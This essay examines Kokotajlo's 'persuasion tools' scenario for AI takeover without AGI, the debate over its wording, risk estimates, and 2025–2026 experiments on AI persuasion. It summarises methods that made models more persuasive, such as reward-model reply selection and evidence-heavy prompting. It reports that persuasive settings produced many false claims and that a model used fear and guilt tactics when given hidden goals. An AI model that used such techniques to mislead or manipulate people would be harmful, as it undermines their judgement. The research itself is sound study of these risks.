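# Kokotajlo's persuasion tools scenario: how narrow AI could shape the future before AGI

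## The 2020 post and what it meant by takeover

The persuasion tools scenario is a proposed way AI could do lasting damage to humanity's prospects before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A persuasion tool is a technology that helps its user change what other people believe, value or do. In the scenario, these tools improve, political and religious movements adopt them, and societies get worse at reasoning together, so they handle more powerful AI badly when it arrives. People control the tools throughout, and no machine needs agency, meaning goals of its own that it plans and acts to achieve.

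Daniel Kokotajlo set out the scenario in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), posted on 20 November 2020 while he was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case outcomes of advanced AI. He marked the argument as speculation before the post's first sentence. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, the post is subtitled "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" The copy on the Center's own site has "takeoff" instead of "AGI". Takeoff is the field's word for a period in which AI abilities climb steeply.

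Kokotajlo began with worries that two other LessWrong writers had voiced. Wei Dai imagined software that takes any conclusion and any audience and returns the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Once it existed, nobody could join a discussion without the risk that someone would hijack their values. A user who writes as Benquo asked whether most people already live in such a world. For them, taking an argument at face value would be a security hole, and the sensible policy would be to ignore clever reasoning and judge whether the speaker is a friend, by signs of group membership that are hard to fake. The last of the opening quotations comes from a list of unusual AI disasters by Dai, in which "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane". (A meme, in this literature, is any idea or practice that spreads by copying from person to person.)

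### Six kinds of tool

The Center on Long-Term Risk text describes six kinds of persuasion tool, including analyzers and feeders. Analyzers study an audience. Campaigns and advertisers already had focus groups, demographic data and A/B tests, which try two versions of a message on two groups and keep the better one. A stronger analyzer would guide the writing and placing of many more types of content. Feeders choose what people see. News feeds and, to some extent, Google Search run on recommendation algorithms, so even people who search for an answer see a selection. Kokotajlo was fairly sure that selective reporting was a much bigger problem than the fake news and conspiracy theories people were then discussing.

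Chatbots address the target directly. A company could tune a companion bot like Xiaoice, which is popular in China, to keep millions of people talking every day, then retrain it to convince them that a certain government is good or a certain conspiracy theory is false. A coach reads the conversation so far, plus whatever its user knows about the other person, and suggests what the user should say next. Kokotajlo also listed drugs. He mentioned rumours that scopolamine makes people suggestible and said they might be false, but thought someone might still invent a drug with that effect. The "Imperius Curse", named after a mind-control spell in Harry Potter, is an input that gets an AI system, rather than a person, to agree to a request or change its beliefs.

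The breadth of this list makes the argument easier to defend. Analyzers and feeders were already in daily use in 2020, so Kokotajlo only had to predict that existing tools would improve faster than people's defences against them. He thought this plausible before AGI, mainly because AI and data analysis were advancing so quickly.

### From better tools to worse judgement

If the balance does tip towards the tools, believers in an ideology will use them on each other, to keep them believing, and on outsiders, to win them over. Kokotajlo used "ideology" broadly, for any bundle of memes that holds its adherents and recruits new ones. Ideologies then become harder to leave and better at spreading, and he expected fewer and stronger ones to result. This worsens collective epistemology, the post's term for how well a community notices problems, weighs evidence and reaches true beliefs. Society therefore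 becomes worse at noticing and solving problems, including those of AI safety and governance.

Besides the dangers from AI, Kokotajlo thought this chain could lead to a third world war, revolutions, sectarian conflict and terrorism, along with less dramatic harms such as the suppression of science and the refusal to compromise. He thought democracies might be at a major disadvantage against autocracies. He called the overall effect an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. He considered ideological strife especially bad at a time when humanity has large new collective problems to recognise and solve. He also thought that damage to just the small community working on AI risk, or to the groups it hopes to influence, would be almost as harmful as a decline across all of society.

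One objection is that strong ideologies need not lead to bad collective judgement. If every side in a dispute has excellent argument-making software, the side that is right may gain the most, because it has the best material. Kokotajlo considered this possible but not probable, because about two decades of widespread internet use had not produced that result. This is thin evidence, since it is one observer's impression of one period, and he granted in the same post that search engines, Wikipedia and online forums had helped people to reason together. He also thought that well-chosen rules of debate might let the truth win in some domains.

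Kokotajlo's prediction was much milder than the quotations at the head of the post. He thought the tools would probably improve gradually and slowly, defences would improve too, and the net result would be "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". He did not think memetic warfare was likely to drive the world insane, but he did not rule out a more extreme outcome than he predicted, especially if AI abilities rose over years rather than days. He also insisted that small declines were worth knowing about.

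Kokotajlo's post gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were "the new Cause X", more important even than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Cause X is an effective altruism term for a problem that the movement has overlooked and that outranks the ones it already works on. The 5% was his estimate that the problem would outrank alignment, not that it would cause a catastrophe or damage public reasoning at all. He expected some damage, but doubted that anyone could do much to prevent it, since plenty of people were already warning about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms. He wanted the subject studied largely as preparation, because someone who expects public debate to be in poor shape when powerful AI arrives will favour different AI policies now.

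### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's use of "takeover" for a modest decline in public reasoning depends on a definition from a companion post published a few weeks earlier. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* starts from career advice. People who expect AGI soon often reason that a long course of study isn't worth starting, because AI may have taken over before they can use what they learned. Kokotajlo replied that they should care about an earlier date, the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That date may come years before any AI is in control.

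He offered three ways to reach it. In one, a superhuman AGI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. In another, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible. In the third, a small version of the persuasion scenario, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but politics has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, had made the same general point about catastrophes with delayed effects, such as climate change, where the time to watch is when action can still help.

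Under this definition, anything that reduces the influence of people working on AI risk makes "takeover" come earlier. Kokotajlo could therefore treat persuasion tools as a matter of AI timelines, even though no AI in the scenario seizes power.

In the discussion under *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a reviewer objected that there is no such date. The reviewer compared the problem to deciding when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground, which depends on what is available to stop it. If a one-kilogram ball falls from rest and the only means is a net that can hold an object with momentum up to *p*, it becomes too late at *t* = *p*/(*mg*), or *p*/9.8 seconds for this ball. A stronger net makes that moment later. The reviewer added that influence over AI is lost gradually and in countless ways. Some was lost when OpenAI launched, and some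 in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment.

Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this but thought it did little to weaken his point. He had defined the loss relative to the influence that a particular "we" has now, so earlier losses do not count. He had also conceded in the post that control might slip away over several years and might already have begun to. Another reader defended the date as a toy model, useful for discouraging plans that assume people will keep their present influence until the end.

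The objection has more force against the persuasion scenario than against the other two. A rival developer's release of an unaligned AGI would happen on a particular date, whereas public debate decays gradually and can recover. Officials who ignore a danger for ten years may take it seriously in the eleventh. The argument doesn't need a date, only that people who want to reduce AI risk lose influence faster with persuasion tools than they would without them. That claim is easier to defend, but "takeover" is an odd word for a gradual loss of influence.

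### The dispute over the title

Sam Clarke said as much in *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum comments. He had found the post useful and often cited it, but asked why the title referred to AI takeover. The effects it described looked to him like a risk factor, or like a way for some humans to concentrate power over others. He could imagine a case for takeover by a narrow AI with goals, but not by an AI without goals, which would have no reason to seek power.

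Kokotajlo told Clarke that the phrase "was a mistake in retrospect" and that he no longer remembered why he had written it. He guessed that he had been alluding to the point of no return. He also suggested a second reading, in which an ideology that uses AI tools to entrench itself and conquer the world counts as a strange case of AI takeover because AI systems end up directing what everyone does.

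In a further comment he argued for this reading by comparing two stories. In the first, an AGI with goals of its own persuades people to help it fill the world with paperclips. Humans do the fighting, the research and the accounting, so to an onlooker it seems that one group of humans is conquering the rest, but everyone would still call this an AI takeover. In the second, the AGI is replaced by a mere persuasion tool. Some people set it, as a joke, to persuade its listeners to maximise paperclips, then try it on themselves and are persuaded. While the effect lasts, they decide to keep using and upgrading the tool so that their new goal never fades, and they set out to conquer the world. The two stories look alike from outside, and Kokotajlo argued that in both of them an AI causes a group of humans to remake the world according to inhuman values.

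The two stories are alike, but the goal comes from a different place in each. In the AGI story, the machine has an aim and the humans serve it. In the tool story, the aim comes from the humans' own joke, and the tool only stops them from giving it up. Kokotajlo's own list of persuasion tools includes drugs. If the tool story counts as a takeover, then a sect whose members take a loyalty drug every morning has been taken over by the drug, and few people would describe it that way. These people have lost the ability to change their minds, and nobody else has gained it. That loss is serious and perhaps permanent, but Clarke's descriptions fit it better than "takeover" does. A recommendation algorithm would come closer to the post's title. One commenter pointed out that Facebook's already works to persuade people to stay on Facebook. If an algorithm like that came to spread whatever opinions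 kept people scrolling, no person would have chosen those opinions.

Kokotajlo called the paperclip story "super unrealistic" and moved to a likelier version, in which many people use persuasion tools on themselves to become firmer believers in what they already believe. Almost none of those creeds will be wholly true and good, and an effect of a few percentage points would be enough to matter to society. This version is much more plausible, but it no longer supports the analogy, because a tool that weak cannot lock in anyone's goals. Suppose a movement loses 10% of its members each year, and a persuasion tool cuts the loss to 7%. Without new recruits, the movement would lose half of its original members in about nine and a half years instead of six and a half, and after 25 years it would keep 16% of them instead of 7%. An effect of that size could change which movements dominate a country,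 but most members would still be free to leave. The likely, weaker tool is therefore a risk factor, and something like a takeover would require a stronger tool that is unlikely. Kokotajlo granted that his was "certainly a non-central case" of AI takeover and said that he did not care about the terminology.

### How large a risk

Kokotajlo's 5% can be compared with a 2021 estimate by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who drew heavily on ideas from fellow researcher Carl Shulman. Barnes estimated that the threat from AI persuasion was maybe ten times smaller than the threat from standard alignment failure, but still large enough to justify work on it if the work was fairly tractable.

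The two figures, neither of which came from data, measure different things, and one person could believe both. Let *r* be the importance of the persuasion problem divided by the importance of alignment. Kokotajlo puts the probability that *r* > 1 at 0.05, and Barnes estimates that *r* is about 0.1. If someone's uncertainty about *r* is log-normal with a median of 0.1, a 5% chance that *r* exceeds 1 implies a standard deviation of 1/1.645, or about 0.6, powers of ten. Their best guess could then easily be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, which is reasonable for such a speculative subject. The comparison is loose, though, because Barnes was comparing the size of two threats, while a judgement about which cause is more important may also depend on how much extra effort would achieve.

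Barnes's ratio also depends on how one separates persuasion from alignment. It covers persuasion as a distinct problem, for example a world in which AI systems do what their users ask and the users' own reasoning suffers. Barnes thought it might be equally reasonable to say that a quarter of the scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion. Persuasion looks much more important on that count, but many of the added scenarios involve an AI with aims of its own, which Kokotajlo set out to do without in his post.

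## Whether AI can out-persuade people before general intelligence

Kokotajlo's argument starts from a forecast that persuasion tools would improve faster than people's defences before AGI arrived. In 2020 he had reasons for this but no measurements. Persuasion doesn't require general intelligence, he argued, since weak versions of most of the tools were already in use. He also thought persuasion could improve a lot, because many strategies work only after someone has refined them on a great many people, and no human persuader gets that much practice. He imagined software learning from millions of conversations that a particular series of challenges and changes of subject makes people in a certain demographic much readier to accept an argument for machine rights a week later. Language models had made it easy to measure something as subtle as a user's ideology, so developers could train systems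 to change it. A system that talks to the whole population all the time would also learn what works much faster than past propagandists did.

Kokotajlo thought even modest gains could matter. A coach that made its user's requests 30% more likely to succeed would, in his view, be "a big deal". He also suspected that people had avoided developing some tools because of ethical concerns and risk, in which case progress could be quick once somebody started.

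Beth Barnes's 2021 report, *Risks from AI persuasion*, argued that persuasion would be a much easier problem for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than seizing power, because the task is shorter. An AI that seizes power has to plan over months or years, whereas a persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, and the trainer can ask the listener right afterwards whether it worked. Persuasion would still be much easier to train even if the reward depended on the listener's opinion several days later. The data is also affordable. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of people's time, or 30 million ten-minute chats.

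Barnes also gave a reason to expect AI persuasion to fail. Humans evolved in an environment where they benefited from manipulating others and resisting manipulation, so an untrusted stranger should have few easy ways to change what someone does. The evidence up to 2021 fitted this. MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, achieved little, political canvassing in the United States had small effects if any, and only about 5% of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Barnes replied that personal attention had always been scarce. A charismatic, opinionated spouse probably influences people far more than a campaign does, and AI could give everyone a companion like that.

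She estimated what might be possible with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans. She gave a 15% chance to an AI so convincing that half of the people who were warned it might lie and then talked to it would trust it above every other source for the next few days. She gave a 30% chance to a companion with the influence of that charismatic spouse, and 30% to an assistant whose advice people prefer to their friends'. She called the numbers "very made-up".

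### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such chat. It averaged 9.4 percentage points across the conditions. A chat with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

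One part of the project tested whether a machine could learn persuasion from feedback. The team trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 persuasive conversations for which they knew how each person's opinion had changed. The reward model predicted how persuasive a possible next reply would be, given the conversation so far. In a live chat, the chat model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest. In the simplest version, the chat model itself learned nothing from the feedback, so the whole gain came from choosing among replies it might have given anyway.

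With open-source Llama models as the talkers, this selection added 2.32 points. Imitation added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Barnes had listed proficient humans as a good source for a model to copy, but Hackenburg and colleagues had models copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier AI dialogues. Cheap measurement and fast feedback therefore made models more persuasive, as Kokotajlo expected, with about 0.2% of the conversations in Barnes's budget. Selection added only about 0.6 points on models already heavily trained by commercial developers. Those models may give answers too similar for the scorer to find one that is much better.

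Bigger models were more persuasive, gaining 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the two were thought to be the same size. At the measured rate, matching that gain through scale alone would take about 160 times the computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

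Most of these systems were general chatbots instructed to persuade, so the results are better evidence about persuasion as a by-product of general ability than about the specialised tools Kokotajlo described. The best evidence for a specialised tool is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. When the reward model chose its replies, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues inferred that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems. That is probably right, but the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model did not achieve this result alone.

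### Facts, tailoring and accuracy

The team also tried eight sets of instructions. The best, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved people 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. That 27% improvement is close to the 30% Kokotajlo thought would be a big deal, though he was imagining requests being granted, and this study measured shifts in opinion. Two techniques well regarded by psychologists did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

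The information prompt may not work generally. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports no overall gain from the same wording on newer models. In its second experiment, the prompt raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. (These figures count people who changed their minds to support a position, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale.) Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged the listener to act, such as by calling a representative, were associated with larger changes of opinion. The study covered only two American issues, immigration and the minimum wage, so it does not overturn a result based on 707 issues, but it does suggest that the best instructions depend on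 the model.

Tailoring arguments to the individual was central to Kokotajlo's machine-rights example, but it added very little in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They gave models the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in later experiments also age, education, party and other details. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The results may differ because a chatbot already tailors its case when it replies to the person, so a profile adds little, whereas a fixed message has no other way to adapt. The software in Kokotajlo's example also had far more information than a short questionnaire provides. Still,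 the method that worked was learning from many people at once, which did not require detailed knowledge of any one person.

Settings that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking software, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. The falsehoods look like a by-product of saying more, because one model that was told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. That inaccuracy matters as much for public reasoning as the size of the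 effect, since a campaign that only wants to win would choose those settings.

### Against human experts

None of this shows that AI persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. Members of the public chatted with either an AI or a human persuader and were not told which. The human persuaders included the best of 1,154 entrants to a persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters picked the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment added canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

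| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These figures come from a statistical model that pools the first three experiments. A second model uses only the first two and compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment. In that model, which is the better one for judging the effect of coaching, the AI's lead over the debaters is 6.0 points. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They then used about 50% more factual claims, and the AI's lead shrank to 4.1 points. Their own improvement, about one point, was too small to distinguish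 from chance.

The AI's lead seems to have come mostly from writing faster and at greater length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

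The result may therefore depend on the debaters having to type. They wrote at about 34 words a minute, including thinking time, while ordinary speech runs at around 150, so a face-to-face debate would remove much of their handicap. The experimenters had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the humans' messages, which also stopped the debaters from using prepared passages. But much political persuasion now happens in text, where a campaign using AI would keep the advantage.

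The August 2024 GPT-4o, which is not generally considered an AGI, moved people 8.6 points in the earlier study, about as much as the elite debaters did in this one. The two studies used different issues and control groups, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that AI reached expert level at text persuasion while it was still far behind experts in many other fields.

Barnes's evolutionary argument holds up better than the size of these effects might suggest. Persuaders succeeded by making many relevant claims, which should change a reasonable person's mind if the claims are true. Nobody found a trick that bypasses people's judgement. But listeners were bad at telling whether the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). People may well have evolved to be wary of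 strangers who want something from them, but that wariness does little to protect them from a polite stranger who makes 37 factual claims.

### Opinions and actions

Barnes warned that survey answers are a poor training signal, because people do not always believe or act on what they say. Later experiments support this. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The signing rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than among people who had a neutral chat in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second.

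The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions, and the usual confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. The case for two separate mechanisms rests more on two other findings. In the second experiment, factual argument about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

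A reward model trained on survey answers, like the one in the 2025 experiments, might not help much in getting supporters to act. A movement could instead train on signatures or donations, which are just as easy to count. The trainer's task is easier than Barnes feared, but results about opinions are weak evidence of what people will do.

The AI's lead over humans was widest in fundraising. In the last of the expert experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus, which they could keep or donate to Save the Children, and set Claude Opus 4.6 against canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Information can evidently move people to act, and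 even facts about the issue, the weakest of the eight petition strategies, had raised signing by 16.2 points. But these were all small favours, and the results don't show that a chatbot could change a vote or get someone to give up a month's pay.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Britain and the United States, and most of it concerns politics. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with tasks in public policy, investment and health. The control group read cards that favoured one option. On policy, the AI changed more minds than the cards did. On health, the AI was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already leaned towards when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

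The same experiments measured how often the model used manipulative language separately from whether that language worked. When told to manipulate people about policy, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The extra manipulation made no significant difference to policy opinions, but it did strengthen people's investment views. Counting manipulative phrases would therefore give developers only a rough idea of how much influence a model has.

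### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on the contest with human experts, asking 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

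The effect probably fades more slowly over time. If people lost 60% of it every month, only about one ten-thousandth would be left after ten months, but about a seventh remained. This is a rough inference because the two follow-ups involved different AI models. A lasting shift of two points from a single 14-minute chat is far from a conversion, but it is not negligible, and it falls within the range of small effects that Kokotajlo thought would matter.

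A persuader can use more than one chat, though. Barnes pointed out that an AI need only win enough trust for people to come back before the effect wears off. None of these experiments tested whether repeated persuasion adds up. The nearest evidence is *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Several of the changes in how people dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated use and less from personalisation. But the study was short, and the models gave advice without arguing for a position.

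The most important limit on all these results is that researchers paid people to take part. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held their interest. Still, they had signed up for a paid survey, and few voters seek out a fifteen-minute argument about policy. Suppose one voter in twenty would have such a conversation unpaid. An immediate effect of 12.9 points on those voters would then shift average opinion across the electorate by about 0.6 points at first and about 0.1 points after ten months. A more persuasive system would raise these figures only in proportion to its effect, while a system that people already talk to every day could reach many more of them. Barnes's companion and assistant are systems of that kind, and none of these experiments measured how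 far someone's opinions move after months of using one.

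## How better persuasion could leave fewer and stronger ideologies

Small shifts in opinion matter to Kokotajlo's argument because ideologies compete. He compared the world's memes to a biological ecosystem. Some memes occupy a narrow niche and others are everywhere. Some are dying out, some are spreading, and many hold steady until the climate changes, which in this analogy is what persuasion tools do.

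Kokotajlo expected ideologies to have unequal access to persuasion tools. He thought the balance between them might not change if their tools were equally powerful. But a large movement has more money for tools, and more chat logs, email threads and demographic details to train them on. The tools also improve with use, so the movement that uses them most pulls further ahead. He therefore expected the shift to fewer, stronger ideologies to be rapid. Each might also be more unified than ideologies are today, because members who all listen to the same centrally controlled tool are less likely to split.

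In a comment on Barnes's report, Kokotajlo also considered censorship. He imagined AI making propaganda twice as effective and cutting the cost of censorship a hundredfold, so that one censor with AI assistants could do the work of hundreds or thousands. Ideologies with the newest technology would then gain followers from ideologies without it and from people who had no strong ideology before. He thought this world would be very dangerous even if chatbots turned out not to matter much.

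### A worked example

Kokotajlo wrote that a tool giving an ideology's memes a 10% higher replication rate would be a big deal. A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, gives an idea of how big. Suppose 1% of people hold an ideology, and in each round of copying its adherents pass on their views at 1.1 times the rate of everyone else. If *p* is the ideology's share before a round, its share afterwards is

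*p′* = 1.1*p* / (1.1*p* + 1 − *p*)

The ratio of adherents to non-adherents grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. It starts at 1/99 and reaches 1 when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives *n* ≈ 48.2, so the ideology passes half the population in the 49th round. If every rival gains the same 10%, the factor of 1.1 cancels out and no ideology's share changes.

Forty-nine rounds take over 1,200 years if people mostly take their ideology from their parents, but about four years if they copy each other monthly. The advantage also has to last, because if rivals obtain the same tool after ten rounds, the ideology stops growing at 2.6%.

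When Kokotajlo's point about size is added to the model, equal access to the technology no longer keeps the shares fixed. Suppose two movements divide a population 55 to 45, and each grows every round by a fifth of its percentage share. In the first round, the larger movement grows by 11% and the smaller one by 9%. This small gap widens as the larger movement's share increases, and after 30 rounds that movement has more than 90% of the population.

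With real tools, size probably matters less than that. In the 2025 experiments described above, a tenfold increase in computing power added only 1.59 points to a model's persuasive effect. On that scale, a movement with 55% of the resources would be about 0.14 points more persuasive than a rival with 45%. Size may matter more for reach, because a large movement can hold more conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does.

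In the model, everyone holds exactly one ideology and can copy anyone else's. It has no schisms, new ideologies or backlash against heavy-handed propaganda. It also leaves out random drift, conversations with friends and feedback from reality, which Kokotajlo wanted researchers to weigh against propaganda and censorship.

### Stickier ideologies

Sam Clarke argued that the harm could occur even if the number of ideologies stayed roughly constant, if each became "stickier", meaning harder to leave. Debate would get harder and fewer sources would be credible to all sides, so societies would find it harder to coordinate. Clarke compared this to the Covid pandemic, when some people refused vaccines and masks partly because they didn't trust public health advice. Kokotajlo accepted the point and said he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number of ideologies.

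This is a substantial concession because it removes the need for unequal access. When every ideology gets the same tool for holding its members, the shares in the worked example stay the same. That stability could still be harmful, because it may mean that nobody changes their mind any more, including people who are wrong.

Barnes reached a similar conclusion from the way ideologies pass between people. At present they copy badly. Children drift from their parents' views, converts misunderstand, and false ideas are at some disadvantage because they are false. If persuasive AI makes copying more faithful, she argued, truth and chance will matter less, and the ideologies that push hardest to spread themselves will do better. The effect compounds over generations. If 70% of children keep their parents' ideology, about 17% of family lines still hold it after five generations, whereas at 95% the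 figure is 77%. (These percentages are also only an illustration.)

Barnes thought that people who feared manipulation by a rival's AI would then want to see only content that fits their own ideology, and would want the same for their children. AI tutors would make that easier for parents. At the extreme, she foresaw either stable authoritarianism or completely isolated ideological groups with little ability to cooperate. Kokotajlo's few large ideologies fit the first outcome better, and Clarke's sticky ones fit the second.

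One experiment suggests how the isolation might work. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could correct people's economic misconceptions by arguing for the consensus view of academic economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants perceived it as politically biased. A movement could therefore protect its members from outside persuasion tools by convincing them that those tools are biased toward the other side. That would slow the spread of large ideologies, but it would also make the members' mistaken beliefs harder to correct.

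### Whether the problem is AI at all

One reader commented under Kokotajlo's post that the situation was not really about AI. The reader argued that some values, which they called "attractive", are simply easier to persuade people of. Better persuasion helps these values win, but any other change in how people deliberate might do the same. On this view, the outcome depends on how good people are at persuasion relative to the other skills that shape the future. Someone who worries about AI persuasion should perhaps also worry about education, because it makes people better at arguing.

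Kokotajlo agreed that the subject was more about memes and ideologies than AI. But he thought persuasion tools deserved special attention because they would arrive soon, made ideologies stickier and gave an advantage to ideologies whose supporters controlled the technology platforms. As far as he could tell, education had not recently made people much more rational as a group, and he guessed that the internet's effects had swamped any improvement.

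The reader also doubted that the winning values would be strange. The most attractive values under a new technology should resemble those that were most attractive just before it, so they should already be common. And in any zero-sum conflict, one side would gain by pushing people towards more attractive values, so somebody would introduce them anyway. Kokotajlo questioned both steps. Memes evolve much faster than genes, but technology might change faster still, so people might meet new persuasion tools before well-adapted ideas have had time to spread. And few conflicts are truly zero-sum, so both sides might want to avoid a population dominated by the most attractive memes. He conceded that nobody would end up maximising paperclips this way, because that goal would lose to almost any ordinary human value.

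They agreed on the main worry, that attractive values are not guaranteed to be good. The reader thought people might reasonably want to choose which technologies shape their values. The reader also thought people should treat a change in values as potentially irreversible, since those who hold the new values will see no reason to go back. Kokotajlo added that he was also concerned about beliefs. Reality can correct a false belief more easily than a bad value, but he noted that plenty of false beliefs are attractive.

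The reader also tried to estimate how much such drift should matter compared with extinction. If the best future is worth 1, extinction 0, and a future with drifted values *v*, then preventing drift gains 1 − *v*, and saving the drifted civilisation from extinction gains *v*. The two are equally important if *v* is 0.5. For preventing drift to be ten times as important, *v* would have to be only 1/11, or about 9% of the value of the best future, which the reader found very hard to justify. But even if *v* is 0.5, preventing bad drift could be the better use of effort if it is easier.

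### Whether truth gains from better tools

Stronger persuasion tools would be good news if true beliefs were the attractive ones. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum drew on the history of earlier media to defend this hope. One political faction, or a few, may control a new medium at first, but others join, and a slow debate begins in which the truth does well because it is convincing and people want to know it. The reader thought this had happened with writing and radio. Kokotajlo answered that people blame the printing press for helping to cause Europe's religious wars, and radio for the rise of fascism and communism, though he did not know whether the good effects outweighed the bad. He thought science, business, the stock market and sports betting tended towards the truth, but religion and politics did not. When the reader suggested that more reasonable voices might still join social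 media, he replied that almost the whole world was already there.

In his examples, people tend to find out when they are wrong. A bet is usually settled within days, and a firm with false beliefs about its customers loses money. But a voter who is wrong about immigration may never find out, so it isn't clear that a better supply of arguments would help in politics unless people can already tell good arguments from bad ones.

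Experiments on conspiracy theories test that ability. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with Americans about a conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Three rounds of conversation reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. In 2026, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* alerted readers of *Science* to inconsistent screening of participants and a coding error that had added stray rows to the public dataset. That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which reduced the main analyses to 2,044 people but still showed a lasting 20% fall in belief. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced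 the results in two further experiments.

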